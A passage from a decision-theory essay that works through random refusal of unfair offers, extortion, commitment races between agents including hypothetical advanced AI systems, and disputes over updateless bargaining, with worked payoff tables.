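| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% |

People refuse very low offers much more often than is needed to deter them, but those who did well on a test of careful reasoning may have been too lenient about slightly unfair ones. Yudkowsky estimates from a graph that 92% of them accepted $4 out of $10 and 99% accepted $5. A proposer who knew he was facing one of them would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5.

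A responder may have reason to refuse more often than the rule requires if other responders are too forgiving. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some accept it with probability 90%, which gives him $6.30. If he can't tell them apart and more than one in 14 is forgiving, he makes more by offering everyone $3 than the $5 he would get from an even split. The rest must then refuse more often to deter him. If more than five in nine responders always accept $1, demanding $9 earns him more than an even split even if everyone else always refuses.

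Yudkowsky also cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in which people accepted $2 much more readily when they knew the proposer couldn't offer more. This suggests they care about what the proposer chose to do, not only about the unequal result. But it doesn't show that they follow Yudkowsky's rule, since anger at a deliberately mean offer would have the same effect.

### From offers to threats

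*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The threatener and her target are in effect negotiating what the target will give her for not carrying out the threat, and any agreement leaves both better off than if she carries it out. In 2024 Mikhail Samin proposed that targets treat threats like unfair offers, giving in just rarely enough to make threatening unprofitable.

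The earlier formula still works if its terms are chosen carefully. F is now what the threatener would have got by cooperating or leaving the target alone, k is what she gets if the target gives in, and d, which is usually negative, is what she gets if she has to carry out the threat.

Samin's example is a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair and worth an average of 2 to each. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability below (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97%, so that the committed driver averages less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss.

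The same method applies to the earlier blackmail cases. In the virus case, F is 0, k is $100 million and d is −$150 million, so the agent should pay with a probability below 150/250, or 60%. For the demand for $1,000 to suppress damaging information, the limit is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%.

| Once the threat has arrived | Target's average if she always gives in | If she follows the rule | If she never gives in |
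|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −1 | −3.8 | −100 |
| Virus | −$100m | −$120m | −$150m |
| Damaging information | −$1,000 | about −$2,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Under Yudkowsky's 2013 principle, an agent never gives in to blackmail. If she instead refuses with a set probability, she usually loses far less when someone threatens her by mistake, and anyone who understands her policy still has no reason to threaten her. The advantage is greatest when carrying out the threat would leave the threatener much worse off, because even a tiny chance of refusal is then enough to deter him.

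But the target has to know something about the threatener's payoffs. If the virus would really cost the researcher only $50 million, paying 60% of the time would earn her $60 million and cost her $20 million on average, for a profit of $40 million. The highest safe probability of paying would be 50/150, or one third. A cautious target should therefore assume the lowest plausible cost to the threatener and the highest plausible gain. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about these payoffs to refuse every time.

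If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, d equals F and the formula also tells the target never to give in. This would be bad advice for someone whose bank will repossess her house if she stops paying the mortgage. As a reader of Samin's proposal pointed out, the bank would repossess the house because that is the best way to recover its money. It isn't accepting a loss to frighten her, so its warning isn't the relevant kind of threat. To apply the rule, she has to know whether the other side would want to carry out the action after she refused.

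Another reader doubted that a citizen would gain by sometimes refusing to pay taxes. The government is much stronger than he is, and nearly everyone else pays, so his refusal wouldn't change its policy. As with a blackmailer who threatens every trader, a target gains from refusing only if the other side's decision to threaten depends on how the target, or people who reason the same way, will respond.

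### When both sides think they deserve more

People often disagree about what is fair. Suppose each player in the $10 example thinks that $6 is their own fair share, leaving $4 for the other. The proposer asks for $6, and the responder accepts with a probability just under 4/6. She therefore refuses just over a third of the time, although neither player is trying to cheat. On average, he gets just under $4 and she gets about $2.67.

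The waste grows quickly as their claims move apart:

| Each player's idea of their own fair share | Highest chance of agreement | Average total they share |
|---|---|---|
| $5.01 | 99.6% | $9.96 |
| $5.50 | 82% | $8.18 |
| $6 | 67% | $6.67 |
| $7 | 43% | $4.29 |
| $8 | 25% | $2.50 |

Reasonable people can easily disagree about what split is fair. In *Planecrash*, the children go on to puzzles in which one partner has to work harder than the other. Suppose two children earn 12 sweets, and the first child's effort was worth three sweets and the second's was worth one. Dividing the sweets in proportion to effort gives nine and three. Repaying each child's effort first and then splitting the remaining eight sweets equally gives seven and five. If the first child asks for nine and the second thinks seven would be fair, the second should refuse at least two times in nine.

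Yudkowsky accepted that some waste was unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong had proved that a bargaining method can't both capture all the possible gains and remove every incentive to lie about what one wants. The rule was meant to waste as little as possible while still giving players an incentive to be honest. It largely succeeds where players disagree only slightly, as in the first two rows of the table.

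Armstrong suggested a different compromise in the discussion of the 2013 essay. Each player would get the share that the *other* player considered fair for them. If both claim $6, they get $4 each and throw away $2, which is better for the responder than random refusal and no worse for the proposer. But a player's claim would affect only what the other player gets, so a player would lose nothing by exaggerating it. One reader imagined "pirates", who choose whatever hurts the other side most when their own payoff is the same. Under Armstrong's method, a pirate would claim everything. Under Yudkowsky's, the responder should accept slightly less often than F/k, because this small penalty gives a pirate a reason not to exaggerate.

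In 2017, *Cooperative Oracles* generalized the 2013 idea. Each player specifies the set of outcomes in which they don't consider themselves exploited. Whatever the others do, a player must have some response that keeps the outcome in this set, and the acceptable responses must not change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. If these conditions hold, at least one outcome is acceptable to everyone, and the players choose one that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off or leaving somebody exploited.

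In one example, two players would get 1 each by cooperating fully in a prisoner's dilemma, but each thinks a fair result is 1.1 for themselves and 0.8 for the other. If a player gets less than 1.1, they require the other's payoff to fall below 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. If both end up with x, then x = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − x), so x is about 0.77. Each loses nearly a quarter of what they could have had, and gets less than the 0.8 they would have received by accepting the other's proposal.

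In *Planecrash* the children expect to learn from their refusals and come to agree as they keep playing. But someone who always adjusts towards her opponents is exploitable again, since a stubborn opponent can shift her idea of fairness by refusing to move. Samin thought that children could reasonably adjust to one another while learning how much effort various tasks take, but that adults shouldn't adjust towards an unequal split when dealing with strangers. If neither side adjusts, a large honest disagreement can leave them almost as badly off as a policy of never giving in.

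The rule also protects only people who can refuse. In the discussion of *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, a commenter described random refusal as the usual way to enforce fairness. The essay's author agreed that it works, but thought that a person dividing money should consider the recipient even if the recipient can't punish her. She would then have to value fairness for its own sake, and no strategy for responding to demands can make her do that.

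### When a refusal isn't final

The proof assumed that the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, but a real buyer or seller can often make another offer. Suppose a proposer demands $9 of $10, and the responder accepts half the time. Whenever she refuses, he offers her $5, and she accepts. He averages 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 5 = $7, and she averages $3.

He can do even better if she treats each offer as a separate game. He starts by demanding $9 and lowers his demand by $1 after each refusal, until he reaches $5. If she accepts each demand with probability F/k, they always reach an agreement, and he averages $8.33. She averages $1.67, only $0.67 more than if she had accepted $1 at once.

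Samin replied that the responder should always refuse the first offer from someone who might return with a better one, then explain her rule and apply it only to an offer she knows is final. The general formula gives the same answer. If a fair offer will follow every refusal, d, the proposer's payment after a refusal, is $5, so the highest safe probability of accepting the unfair offer is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), or zero. If the delay would reduce that payment to $4.50, she could accept the $9 demand up to one time in nine.

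Another suggestion was that the responder ignore any further unfair offers after refusing one. This stops the proposer from reducing his demand a dollar at a time, but he can still demand $9 and then make a fair offer. Refusing the fair offer too would remove his advantage, but she would lose a good bargain.

A seller can also have honest reasons for making a second offer. Another buyer may have dropped out, or the goods may be worth less than he thought. A responder who refuses to reopen negotiations would miss these bargains, but one who reopens them whenever the other side gives a good reason will encourage it to invent reasons. The reader who raised this problem could find no strategy that avoided both losses. Samin's reply works only if she can recognise a final offer.

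### Keeping to the odds

The responder must also be willing to refuse when the random draw comes up "refuse." A CDT responder would accept anyway unless she had bound herself beforehand. An updateless responder would refuse, but the policy works only if the proposer believes that she will.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried this on his employer. Before his annual review, he told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible result: 100% for the highest rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if he were put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

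The author offered his boss a way to verify a random choice, but his boss didn't think it was necessary and never saw the roll. The author worked in financial risk management, where people are used to thinking about probabilities, and a reader warned that colleagues elsewhere might regard the same announcement as a nasty trick. A single case in which he stayed is also weak evidence about whether the odds affected his rating.

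Another reader asked why someone who can announce her odds in advance should settle for $5. He suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share she is offered. That policy would fail because a proposer would maximise his own average by offering her two thirds of the money, which she would accept 4/9 of the time, for an average of only $2.96. Under a better policy, she would always accept $9 and would accept lower offers so rarely that the proposer would average less than $1 from any of them. A CDT proposer would then offer her $9.

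Such a policy is itself an unfair demand, and the proposer can apply the same rule to it. If he offers her $9 just under 5/9 of the time, and otherwise makes an offer that she will refuse, she averages less than $5, so she would have done better to announce fair odds. This works only if the proposer also follows the rule and has roughly the same idea of what is fair.

A proposer might instead reply that he had already fixed his offer at $2 before he knew whom he would be playing. Under the rule, the responder accepts just under 5/8 of the time, so he averages just under $5 and has gained nothing by fixing his offer first. But she averages about $1.25, when accepting would have given her $2, and her chance of refusing can no longer affect his offer. Her policy discourages such offers only if he takes it into account before he fixes his offer, and he may have deliberately avoided learning it.

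## The race to commit before learning about the other side, from 2019

If a proposer avoids learning the responder's policy, her refusals can't influence what he offers. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when both sides try this. It states in general form a worry that others had discussed since 2009.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, a word he uses narrowly for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. If a robber threatens such an agent, she ignores the fact that he has no right to do so and only compares what will happen if she pays with what will happen if she doesn't.

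Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives other people have set up and so give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually hides their tendency to give in. A child may refuse to hand over her lunch money today because she expects more bullying tomorrow if she gives in. But when the stakes are high enough, or nobody else is watching, concern for her reputation is no longer enough to make her refuse.

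When two such agents meet, the one who learns of the other's commitment conforms to it. Each therefore wants to commit first and has a reason not to learn what the other has committed to.

Repeated dealings don't always prevent this. Suppose both players start by expecting that the first will stop cooperating for good if he ever gets less than $9. The second player then does best by giving him $9 every time. Kokotajlo linked this to the folk theorem, a group of results showing that very different outcomes can be stable in a repeated game. When a reader asked how the theorem supported his argument, he said he had meant it as an intuition, not a proof.

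His main concern is with advanced AI. A system that can rewrite its own code could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, and might do so before it was wise enough to choose its commitments well. He was not certain that this would be a serious problem. As an example of the danger of early commitments, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily had no way to bind herself to the threat.

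### What "first" means

Each agent learns about the other in some order while also making choices. In this argument, whether she commits "first" depends on how much she has learned about the other when she commits, not on clock time.

Suppose the machine in the demand game writes down 1 on Monday because it has predicted that the person will write 9 on Friday. The person is first in Kokotajlo's sense, even though the machine wrote first, because the machine's number depends on the person's, while the person's doesn't depend on the machine's detailed calculations. If two people each sign a binding demand without knowing about the other's, neither is first, even if one signs a year earlier.

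A player who deduces the other side's demand is in the same position as one who reads it in a letter, so good predictors tend to lose the race. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that the race is really for knowledge, and that more knowledgeable agents should usually win it. Kokotajlo answered that an agent who knows almost nothing can commit to a plan that favours itself, and to war if the other side refuses. A better-informed coward will foresee the commitment and go along with the plan.

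### A race over $10

The demand game is a simple model of this race. Before learning anything about the other side, each player either commits to demanding $9 or waits. A player who waits learns what the other did and gives the best reply. If both wait, they split the money equally.

| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Waits** | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| **Commits** | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

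This is another game of Chicken. Let c be the probability that the other player commits. The two choices are then worth:

- Committing: 9(1 − c)
- Waiting: 1 × c + 5(1 − c), which simplifies to 5 − 4c

Committing is better if c is below 0.8, and waiting is better if it is above 0.8. There are two equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits, but the players can't reach either without some way to settle who does which. If they choose independently and follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to commit 80% of the time.

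Both then commit in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of games and get nothing. Exactly one commits in 32% of games, and both wait in the remaining 4%. Each player averages $9 × 0.2 = $1.80, compared with $5 if neither had been able to commit.

The result depends on the size of the demand they can commit to. If the demand is d dollars, with d between 5 and 10, then by the same calculation each player commits with probability (d − 5)/5 and receives d(10 − d)/5 dollars on average.

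| Demand | Chance that each commits | Chance that both commit | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | 4% | $4.80 |
| $7 | 40% | 16% | $4.20 |
| $8 | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| $9 | 80% | 64% | $1.80 |

If committing first gets a player only slightly more than half, the race does little harm. As the reward for being first grows, more players try for it, and their commitments conflict so often that their average payoff falls.

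Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing sooner, and that the second will push them to commit earlier than is good for them as a group. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking most of the pot and ending the game. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would rather take the money one turn before the other does.

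### Colliding over what is fair

Players can also end up in conflict when neither of them is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about bullying and then commit to punishing it severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their earlier commitments bind them to fight.

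The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard ways to divide a gain. Under the Nash solution, the players choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each player gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

The two answers agree when the players are in the same position, but can differ when they aren't. Suppose there is $10 to share, but the second player can't use more than $6.

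| Principle | First player | Second player | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest possible product |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $6.25 | $3.75 | Each gets 62.5% of his or her maximum |

If the first player has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and the second to the Nash division, their claims total $11.25 and they both get nothing. Talking briefly first might have prevented this, but each had a reason to commit before they talked.

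### When committing stops paying

In the model, players who wait always accept a $9 demand. Suppose instead that they follow Yudkowsky's refusal rule and accept the remaining $1 only 55% of the time.

| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Waits** | $5, $5 | $0.55, $4.95 |
| **Commits** | $4.95, $0.55 | $0, $0 |

Waiting is now the better choice whatever the other player does. If both players know this, both wait, and each gets $5. They no longer race to commit, although both still can.

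But a player has to believe that the other side will refuse often enough. Let g be the chance that a waiting player is the kind who always gives way, and let a be the chance that one who follows the rule accepts. Against a player who is waiting, committing to $9 is worth 9g + 9a(1 − g), which is more than $5 when:

**g > (5 − 9a)/(9 − 9a)**

| How often rule-followers accept | Committing pays if the chance of meeting someone who always gives way is above |
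|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 0% | 56% |

With the rule in its usual form, even a 2% chance that the other side will give way makes committing worthwhile. Players can make committing less profitable by refusing more often, but then they lose more whenever someone has committed anyway.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears to have committed. He would apply his refusal rule to an unfair demand no matter when the other side had committed to it, so committing first wouldn't help them.

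He was also suspicious of any theory in which the weaker reasoner gets $9. Long before, he had doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other could do no better than betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and that doubt had led him to look for a new decision theory. He suggested treating commitment races with the same suspicion.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He had said that races occur between consequentialists in his narrow sense, and someone who refuses an unfair offer because it is unfair isn't one of them. He thought that agents that deserve to be called "rational" would probably handle such cases well, but he was less confident about the AI systems people would build. Anyone who asks experts for a theory of rational choice will get CDT, EDT or the advice to give the best reply to one's opponent. A system might also learn to reason this way early, because it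 works well when there are no other agents, and be caught in a race before it could adopt something better.

Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, was less sure that a solution exists, even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and had made little progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky accepted this and said there was a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve. He had only been describing properties a solution should have, he said.

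The refusal rule removes the reason to race in the model, as the second payoff table shows. The remaining dispute is about why each side should expect the other to follow the rule.

### The same argument on the other side

Anthony DiGiovanni presses this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He first rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to reach it. In a bargain, a $9–$1 split and an equal split both use up all the money, and the players disagree about which to choose, so a way to secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't settle their disagreement.

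DiGiovanni then considers the proposal that everyone should demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this prevents conflict only if one of two things is true:

- Nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the same policy.
- The other side will choose its policy in response to yours, and will give the best reply.

He finds neither assumption convincing. Two agents might both follow FDT and still bargain differently, because they notice different evidence, model the problem differently or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Experience wouldn't necessarily make them bargain the same way either. How well a bargaining method works depends on the opponent, so agents that have met different opponents may learn different methods.

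The second assumption has a more interesting weakness. Someone who follows the policy of fair demands has deliberately stopped adjusting to what the other side does, because adjusting would invite exploitation. The other side can reason in the same way:

| | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens if I adjust** | People threaten me because I give in | People ignore me because I back down |
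| **So I resolve to** | Refuse whatever they threaten | Carry out my threat whether or not they refuse |
| **This works if** | Threateners adjust to my refusal | Targets adjust to my threat |

Suppose each of two players believes there is a 70% chance that the other will give way to a fixed demand. Committing to $9 then looks worth at least $6.30, compared with $5 for an equal split. Both commit and get nothing, even though each made a reasonable choice given their beliefs.

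Kokotajlo answered a similar objection in the discussion of his own essay. He said that an agent who never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, but she can still be harmed if others have already committed to hurting her. DiGiovanni agreed, but replied that this harm is the hard part of the problem. Someone who carries out a pointless threat may be keeping a commitment that looked profitable when he made it.

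DiGiovanni doesn't expect most agents to make extreme demands. Fair demands are safer because more opponents will accept them. He thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid disastrous conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

### Refusing someone's idea of fairness

Martín Soto raised a related objection with Yudkowsky. A responder who follows the refusal rule wants her opponent to adopt her idea of a fair split, but the opponent can apply the same kind of rule to her idea of fairness.

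Suppose she thinks a fair split is $5 each, and he thinks it is $7 for him and $3 for her. If he demands $7, she accepts just under 5/7 of the time, so he averages just under $5, slightly less than he would get by accepting her split. If she demands $5, he accepts just under 3/5 of the time, so she averages just under $3, slightly less than she would get by accepting his. Each policy should persuade an opponent who adjusts to it, but it has no effect on an opponent who is waiting for the other side to adjust.

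Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently intelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He said that if an opponent insisted on playing that way, he would refuse everything below $9, and no amount of extra sophistication on the opponent's part would change that. He called this the opponent's bad luck. Soto replied that it would also be bad luck for the person who lost the $1. Soto shared some of Yudkowsky's feeling about how a rational agent should behave, but saw no reason to assume that most agents would share it.

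Yudkowsky's 2013 compromise procedure, in which each side makes concessions that leave both worse off than they would be under the split it considers fair, faces a similar difficulty. DiGiovanni points out that one side might still refuse to take part. If it expects its opponent to back down without the procedure, it may worry that the opponent will demand more once the opponent knows the procedure will prevent a costly conflict. The opponent could promise not to, but would then have to prove what it would have demanded if the first side had stayed out.

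### Moving the problem into the starting beliefs

An updateless agent seems to have no need to rush to commit, because when a demand arrives, she can work out what she would have wanted to commit to beforehand and do that. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested this and compared it to travelling back in time to make the commitment.

Kokotajlo asked how much of her present knowledge the agent should keep when she chooses as if from an earlier point. If she keeps too much, she already knows that people are threatening her, so she will choose to give in and others can bully her. If she keeps too little, she may choose something she can now see is foolish. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to it.

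DiGiovanni accepts that an updateless agent might avoid some bad commitments. The agent can later switch to a different rule of fairness if it would have chosen that rule had it thought of it. But the agent still has a reason to ignore the other side's demand. If two updateless agents both ignore that information, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and the result depends on what each believed about the other at the start.

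In the $10 race, an agent should commit if she thinks the chance that the other side commits is below 80%. Here is how three agents with the same decision theory would see it:

| Belief that the other side commits | Value of committing | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.50 | $3.00 | Commit |
| 70% | $2.70 | $2.20 | Commit |
| 90% | $0.90 | $1.40 | Wait |

If two agents like the one in the middle row meet, both get nothing. Better evidence could have changed their beliefs, but updateless agents don't use such evidence to choose their policies.

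In 2024 Soto argued that this is a general limit on updatelessness. An agent gains bargaining power by refusing to adjust to what she learns, but she also gives up the benefit of adjusting, and no theory can fully provide both. Updatelessness alone doesn't settle the best balance, which depends on her prior, meaning her beliefs before she learns anything relevant. She should be stubborn if she starts out believing that most others will simulate her and give the best reply, and flexible if she starts out believing that most others have already committed.

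If her prior also implies that learning about the other side would weaken her position, she will never look at the evidence that would have changed her mind.

A reader proposed designing a decision theory under which information is never harmful, so that an agent would never pay to avoid learning something. Soto thought that only a completely updateless agent could have this property, and that complete updatelessness was a bad idea. A prior will miss too much about the world, and other agents make this much worse. An agent can put more into her prior by thinking longer before she commits to it, but she has to stop at some point, and Soto expected her to stop long before she knew enough to bind herself permanently.

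He didn't claim that conflict was inevitable. In practice, agents may start with beliefs that make it seem safe to think about each other, and may then reach an agreement. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely this was.

### Whether to look at all

If learning about the other side can weaken an agent, she has to decide whether to predict them in the first place. In the $10 race, waiting amounts to looking. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other side has committed:

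| What the player does | If the other has committed | If the other hasn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits without looking | $0 | $9 | $2.70 |
| Looks, and splits equally if she can | $1 | $5 | $2.20 |
| Looks in secret, and commits if the other hasn't | $1 | $9 | $3.40 |

A player who would split the money equally after looking should be willing to pay up to $0.50 to stay ignorant. As in Drescher's problem, though, the information itself does no harm, since looking in secret is the best option. But if others can tell that she always looks and gives way, the share of them who commit to $9 will rise from 70% to 100%.

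Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that a player can also refuse to look at the other side's commitments. In Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see whether the other has thrown away his steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing the wheel away. The reader suggested adding a scanner that beeps when the other car swerves, which would restore the ordinary game without the extreme tactics.

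Kokotajlo asked why a driver would want the scanner, since someone with only a blindfold would have the advantage over someone who could still react. The reader answered that leaving the scanner at home helps only if the other driver knows about it. That is true, but it means that choosing to be blind is itself a commitment. If both drivers leave their scanners behind, each expecting the other to bring one, they may still crash.

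Kokotajlo later suggested limiting what an agent thinks about instead of how long it thinks. The agent could study bargaining and cooperation in general, but avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had adopted a good policy. Demski's method has the agent choose a policy after a short period of calculation, whereas this one lets it take its time over everything except the dangerous topics. But the agent needs to recognise dangerous lines of thought before following them, and some opponents are so simple that it can tell what they will do as soon as it hears about them.

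*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) considers prediction between agents who influence each other without any causal contact. These agents can't test whether an opponent is cooperative by making an offer and waiting for a reply, so how they predict the opponent matters even more.

The choice also depends on how other agents respond when they learn of a commitment. Committing without looking is attractive if most of them give way, but it mainly leads to damaging fights if most refuse. In that case, Kokotajlo thought, others might even join forces against anyone who tried it. He noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Agents who give in to threats can therefore be fairly safe if someone else punishes those who make them, but this protection has to exist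 before the threatening side commits.

### Committing before simulating the other side

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) claims that there is no need to rush. It considers very capable agents (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that can learn about each other only by running simulations. Such an agent can think about its demand for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other side. The only other limit is that it must commit before its reasoning has used so much computing power that nobody else can simulate it and read the commitment.

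The author didn't think that crude, quick agents would win. A real rock has no power to take anything. If an intelligent agent builds a rock-like agent to bargain for it, the other agents are really bargaining with the builder, who also has to choose a demand without seeing theirs.

Since both sides would commit without looking, their claims might overlap. The author therefore proposed a rule for keeping small overlaps from becoming disasters. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each takes half, then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. It also destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x%, then:

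x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x)

This gives x = 47, so they waste 6% of the pie between them. The extra penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, a player could claim 70% at no risk, since he would still keep 49% if the other side objected and would get 70% if it claimed only 30%.

The same rule is much more expensive when the claims are further apart. If both sides claim 50 + e per cent, each ends up with 50 − 3e per cent:

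| Each side claims | Each side gets | Total wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 52% | 44% | 12% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The proposal therefore relies on both sides guessing well. The author expected superintelligent agents to allow for each other's biases and make nearly matching claims.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a solution, but its author became less confident in it within days. On 13 April, the author acknowledged that an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and put the chance that the solution worked at 75%. On 16 April, the author reported a more serious flaw.

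Suppose an agent has resolved to refuse all unfair demands. She could make one exception and give in to a fixed player who committed to his demand before he could know that she would make it. When she meets such a player, she gets $1 instead of nothing. By definition, the exception covers only people whose decision it didn't influence. It therefore doesn't encourage anyone to become a fixed player, so it seems to be an improvement.

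But if agents generally make this exception, players who commit to $9 without knowing about it will get $9. The winning strategy is then to become a fixed player without knowing that doing so wins, so committing before learning anything is again an advantage.

The author suggested that the prospect of refusal could have deterred the fixed player even if his mind was too simple to simulate the agent facing him. Her decision might come from a simpler piece of reasoning, which he could have followed to foresee that she would refuse. In that case, she would be wrong to apply the exception to him. To apply it correctly, she has to find out how he became fixed and what he understood about agents like her at the time.

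## Telling a fixed player from one who chose to be fixed, 2024 to 2026

An agent who gives way only to fixed players she didn't influence has to know how each of them became fixed. Samin's 2024 proposal seemed to make this unnecessary. He advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if its behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the response. He argued that people will throw fewer stones at you if they know that you look only at what a player does.

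### Swerving for a boulder

A reader of the proposal objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her, or a charging animal too stupid to think about how she makes decisions. But a boulder has no payoffs to put into Samin's formula, and Samin had advised targets who know nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse every time. Taken literally, this advice means she should hit the boulder. If she makes an exception for boulders and animals, other agents gain by looking like part of nature, or by never modelling anyone in detail.

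Samin answered that by "stone" he had meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. An agent who follows UDT or FDT swerves for a boulder if her swerving does not affect how many boulders come at her, and stands firm to the extent that swerving brings more. She therefore gives way to a boulder that rolled down the hill through ordinary physics, but not to one that exists because somebody expected drivers to swerve. Samin counts it as a threat if someone turned himself into a boulder because he expected some of the drivers he might meet to give way, even if he was not thinking of UDT followers in particular.

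*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* makes a similar point about the demand game. If a player sees how well the $9 rock does and decides to become one, an opponent who follows logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes UDT and FDT, will refuse because the player didn't have to do this. Building a robot that always names $9 fails for the same reason. Only a natural rock gets the $9, so a player can't get it by copying the rock's behaviour.

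Another reader suggested that an agent could send a boulder instead of becoming one. A company, for example, can staff its complaints line with people who cannot give refunds and who keep their jobs by sending customers away, so arguing with them achieves nothing. A third reader replied that the player who matters is whoever collects the benefit, and that if he disables himself for one encounter or sends a subordinate, that is his move in the game. This seems right about the company, which chose how much authority to give its staff and will choose again if enough customers leave.

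A player can also choose what to want. For Samin, a landlord who evicts a tenant so that he can let the flat to someone else isn't making a threat, and neither is a bank that repossesses a house. But suppose eviction would once have cost the landlord money, and he made himself enjoy it because tenants pay landlords who enjoy evicting. Under Samin's test this is a threat, even though he now sincerely prefers to evict, so the tenant can't identify a threat just by learning what he wants now.

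The charging animal is harder to classify than the boulder or the company. It hasn't worked out what drivers do, but if charging animals get more food because others move aside, natural selection will produce more of them. A general habit of giving way therefore makes charging more common, even though no animal adopted the behaviour to exploit anyone. Under UDT, what matters is whether giving way leads to more charges, so a large population of agents might have reason to stand firm occasionally. A lone driver should swerve, since one driver can't affect how the animals evolve.

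### What could count as evidence

The agent wants to know whether she would face a 9 if players like her refused. She can't observe this directly, but several things are relevant to it.

One way to tell the two apart is to check when the player became fixed. If a rock had a 9 on it before there was anyone to read it, nobody painted it to influence a reader. Timing is weaker evidence about people, who can fix a demand before meeting anyone because they expect most strangers to give way.

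She can also ask who gets the money. If nobody does, she probably faces a natural rock. But someone may benefit from an accident. When a boulder blocks one road, the owner of the toll road beside it earns more, although he had nothing to do with the boulder.

She would learn more by comparing places. If boulders fall on empty roads as often as on busy ones, drivers' habits don't explain the falls. If they fall only where there are drivers to swerve, somebody is probably pushing the boulders.

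A clever opponent can fake much of this. The reader who identified the sender as the real player accepted that a more capable agent might deceive her, but thought this was a problem for every decision theory. That is true of deception in general, but an agent who treats natural 9s more gently gives opponents an extra reason to deceive her, because they can make money by passing as natural 9s. An agent who follows Samin's original advice and looks only at the demand doesn't create that incentive, but she loses money whenever she meets a real rock.

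### How good a disguise has to be

Suppose a share n of opponents are natural rocks with a 9 on them. The rest choose whether to demand $5 or $9, and demand $9 only when it earns them more. As before, a player who always concedes gets $1 from every opponent. A player who follows the refusal rule gets $5 from the opponents who choose and about $0.56 from the rocks, so she does better than the player who concedes as long as n is below 0.9.

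If she could always tell the two groups apart, she could concede fully to the rocks and still refuse the others often enough to deter them. She would then average 5(1 − n) + n = 5 − 4n dollars.

| Natural rocks among opponents | Always concedes | Refuses at random, without checking | Concedes fully to natural rocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.00 | $4.56 | $4.60 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $3.00 |
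| 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| 95% | $1.00 | $0.78 | $1.20 |

Telling a fixed player from one who chose to be fixed is worth 4n/9 dollars per game. That is only about $0.04 when rocks are rare, but it matters when most opponents are rocks, because refusing at random then does worse than conceding.

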